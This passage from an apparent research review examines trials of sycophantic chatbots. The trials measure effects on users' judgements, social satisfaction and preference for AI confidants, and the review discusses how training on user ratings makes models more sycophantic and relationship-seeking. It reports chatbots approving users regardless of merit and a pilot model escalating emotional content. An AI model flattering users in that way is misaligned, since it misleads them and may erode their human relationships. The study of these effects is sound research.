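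All of these differences are between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. No group had a neutral conversation, so the experiments can't show how much of each difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

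### Three weeks of affirmation

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot. They gave every group the same GPT-4o model and varied only how it responded to the user's views. For the neutral chatbot, a second step removed any validating language from each reply.

With this comparison, a single sycophantic conversation seems to have a smaller effect. In a supplementary study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. The researchers didn't repeat Cheng's questions about apologising, so both results can be right. But disapproval may account for much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

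In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, most involving a questionable choice, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between people (the standard deviation).

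| Outcome | Difference in the sycophantic group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between inclination to ask close friends and family for advice and inclination to ask the chatbot | Smaller, d = 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower, d = 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | d = −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | d = −0.08 | No |
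| Intellectual humility | d = 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | d = 0.06 | No |

These effects are small. Average satisfaction with social life was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference (d = 0.20) means that a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

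The result for advice may only show that people liked the more agreeable chatbot more, without any change in what they want from advice. Each week, participants said how inclined they were to consult the chatbot they had been using, so the two groups were rating different products. The difference also appeared early and persisted, whereas a gradual change in people would probably have made it grow. Asking everyone about the same unfamiliar chatbot at the end would have been a better test.

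The fall in social satisfaction is harder to explain this way, because it concerns the rest of a person's life. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the trial didn't randomise how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both measures. The researchers had also classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure when they registered the trial.

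A separate experiment with 592 people supports the idea of a raised standard. After one conversation, participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them than those who had used the neutral one (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). If that feeling led people to talk to their friends less, it could eventually reduce the time they spent together, but the three-week trial found no sign of such a reduction.

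In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if all were equally popular. People who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. If a company offered its users the same choice, most would probably pick the sycophantic version.

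### Choosing between a chatbot and a person

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether talking to a chatbot about emotions makes people more likely to choose one later. In two experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. They analysed data from 944 people.

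Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for a similar conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The assigned partner affected later choices whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human. Only those who had asked for the AI rated its support as better than a human's.

Judging by the numbers in each group, most of the gap seems to have come from the people who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues instead describe the result as AI use making people more willing to choose AI again.

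| Conversation partner | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

The questions asked before and after the conversations differed slightly, so these changes are approximate. But a short conversation with a friendly stranger seems to have moved people towards humans much more than a conversation with the AI moved them towards AI. Many participants found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared. This result is more hopeful than the paper's emphasis suggests.

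The random assignment also wasn't perfect. The program moved people to the AI if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes, and the researchers excluded many more people from the human group than from the AI group because of technical problems or very short conversations.

### A month of daily use

Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

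| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Interest in AI rose nearly as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, although only 9.6% of the open-ended group's conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. This doesn't quite support the claim in the paper's summary that preferences shifted towards AI only when conversations turned personal. A few conversations about emotional support may be enough to change people's minds, or general experience with the chatbot may have made them more willing to confide in it. However, the share who would choose a human fell significantly more than in the non-personal group only among people assigned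 personal topics.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial. Both papers report a four-week trial of 981 people, and Shi and colleagues refer readers to Fang's paper for the other outcomes, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

Fang and colleagues found that neither the assigned topic nor the mode of conversation (text or one of two kinds of voice) had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. The trials' findings are compatible, since someone can become more willing to confide in a chatbot without becoming lonelier or dependent on it. Fang's trial could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people per topic, a simple comparison of two topics would reliably detect only a standardised difference (d)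 of about 0.22 or more, which is larger than the main effects in Ibrahim's trial.

Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so heavy use may have harmed participants, or people who were already lonely may have used it more.

### Personalisation and relationship-seeking

Many chat assistants now remember earlier conversations, which could make their influence stronger. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the previous conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's personality, hobbies and life. For the third, it had no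 personal information.

People's sense of closeness to the chatbot, and their view of its competence and usefulness, changed over the five days mainly because of repeated use. Personalisation had less effect on these, although it did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of repeated conversations from, for example, the effect of answering the same questions every day. The researchers designed it to detect effects of d = 0.30 or more, so they could have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

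During a two-day pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. Before the main trial, they changed its instructions to prevent this. The change was sensible, but the results therefore apply to a more restrained chatbot than the original.

An earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. According to Akbulut and colleagues, relationship-seeking had some effects on users' attachment to the chatbot. Giving the chatbot access to past chats had no detectable effect on its appeal or on users' social and emotional health, but it made users more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool and affected how conscious they thought AI in general was. Here too, users' view of the chatbot changed more readily than their health or social lives.

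### What it takes to measure a preference shift

A preference shift, like any other influence, needs a baseline. The simplest estimate uses a comparison group:

shift = (change in the group with the chatbot) − (change in the comparison group)

In the 28-day trial, willingness to choose AI for personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones, an estimated effect of 12.8 points. Both groups used ChatGPT every day, so this is the effect of discussing personal rather than non-personal topics with it. Estimating the effect of using ChatGPT at all would have required a group without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had such a group, but their main results compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one.

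The groups also have to be large. A trial that compares two groups once, at the end, needs nearly 800 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.20. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. Split into two equal groups, that many people would give an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.41, roughly twice the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found. A null result from a trial of this size would be weak evidence against effects as small as theirs.

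Repeated measurements show whether a change builds up, levels off or fades. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. One mention may reveal little, but a gradual increase over many conversations could be a warning. The question has to stay the same each time. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked about AI chatbots in general and later about the participant's own chatbot, so they left the first answer out of their main analysis. Including it didn't change the conclusion.

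A person whose standards have changed may answer the same question differently even if nothing else has. If someone becomes less satisfied with their friends, the friends may have become less attentive, or the person may have come to expect more. A trial could separate these explanations by having all participants rate the same recorded conversation between two friends. If those who had used a sycophantic chatbot consistently rated the listener as less understanding than the other participants did, their standards had probably changed.

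Measures of behaviour depend less on such standards. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to suggest uses for a household object and tested whether they would accept impossible suggestions from the AI. The trials of advice would benefit from similar measures. Researchers could check whether someone contacted the friend they had quarrelled with, perhaps by asking the friend, though this would require both people's consent. Stated intentions are easier to collect, but people who say they would confide in an AI may not do so.

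These results cannot show whether people's preferences would return to normal after a month without the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured effects straight after the conversation, and Ibrahim, Shi and Akbulut took their final measurements at the end of the study period.

Longer trials have their own problems. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users, and that some participants drop out. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of the participants assigned to a chatbot, which is low for a trial of this kind. The 28-day trial enrolled 2,539 people and included 981 in its analysis. Many of those excluded had missed daily tasks or surveys, so the results come from people willing to talk to a chatbot on a schedule for a month.

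### Whether users notice sycophancy

People can tell a sycophantic chatbot from a challenging one if they are asked how much it validated or challenged them. Participants' ratings in Ibrahim and colleagues' study broadly matched how the researchers had designed each version. But a person can notice that a chatbot agrees with them without realising that it would have agreed whatever they had done.

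Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues seem not to have noticed that the chatbot's view was fixed in advance, and with only one conversation they had no easy way to find out. In their written comments, they described the chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased about equally often whether it had approved or disapproved of them. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, approval also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

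Labelling a reply as AI-written didn't reduce its influence on people's judgements, though they trusted it less and thought it lower in quality than the same reply labelled as human. But the label only identifies the adviser as an AI, without disclosing that it tends to take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing warnings about sycophancy, which might work better.

Some users do work it out. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, along with their comments. Users described several tests:

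- Proposing a bad business idea to see whether the chatbot would object.
- Pretending to be someone else when asking about their own situation.
- Putting the same question to another chatbot or checking it against a book.
- Rewording a question and watching for the answer to reverse.

These are sensible tests because they check whether the chatbot's approval depends on the merits of the case. But people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so the study can't show what share of all users notice it. Noshin and colleagues also found that some users wanted affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation, so noticing sycophancy wouldn't necessarily make them stop using the chatbot.

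Obvious flattery may put people off. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because users found the combination insincere. Cheng and colleagues found weaker evidence of this. In their experiment, approval raised people's trust in the adviser's morals less when its tone was warm. Training a chatbot to sound less gushing while still taking the user's side could therefore make its sycophancy harder to notice. A neutral tone didn't reduce the effect of approval on people's judgements in Cheng's experiment.

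### From model to user and back

A feedback loop exists only if a chatbot's behaviour changes its users, the changed users give different signals, and those signals alter the next version of the chatbot. The trials provide good evidence for the first step, at least for judgements about a conflict and for stated preferences. They also show that people rate sycophantic chatbots higher or choose to continue with them.

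*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training on such ratings changes a model. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each person. Both became more sycophantic, more relationship-seeking and wordier. About two years after the original ratings, 530 of the same people talked to these models and two comparison models without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained ones. Adapting the model to each person added little to this preference, which suggests that it came mostly from qualities that many people like.

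Evidence is missing for the middle step, in which users changed by a chatbot then give it better ratings. In Cheng's and Ibrahim's experiments, people may have rewarded sycophancy only because they already liked agreement. Training on those ratings would make a chatbot more sycophantic, as in *PRISM-X*, even if its users never changed. In the terms used for simulated feedback, this would be gaming rather than tampering.

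The closest evidence comes from Ibrahim's trial, in which people felt better understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it couldn't have been learning about its users. The users themselves had probably changed, such as in how they wrote to it or what they expected. But their mood after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly, so a company that trained on mood ratings would not have seen those ratings rise.

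Simulated users can't settle the question either. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, and it ranked the models in roughly the right order. But it predicted individual judgements poorly, talked about different topics from the real participants, and gave feedback that changed differently over a conversation. Williams and colleagues' simulated users may have similar faults.

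Researchers could test whether a sycophantic chatbot leads its users to reward flattery more. They would randomly assign people to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot for several months, then ask both groups to rate the same new replies. Training one copy of a model on each group's ratings would show whether any difference was large enough to make the next version more sycophantic.
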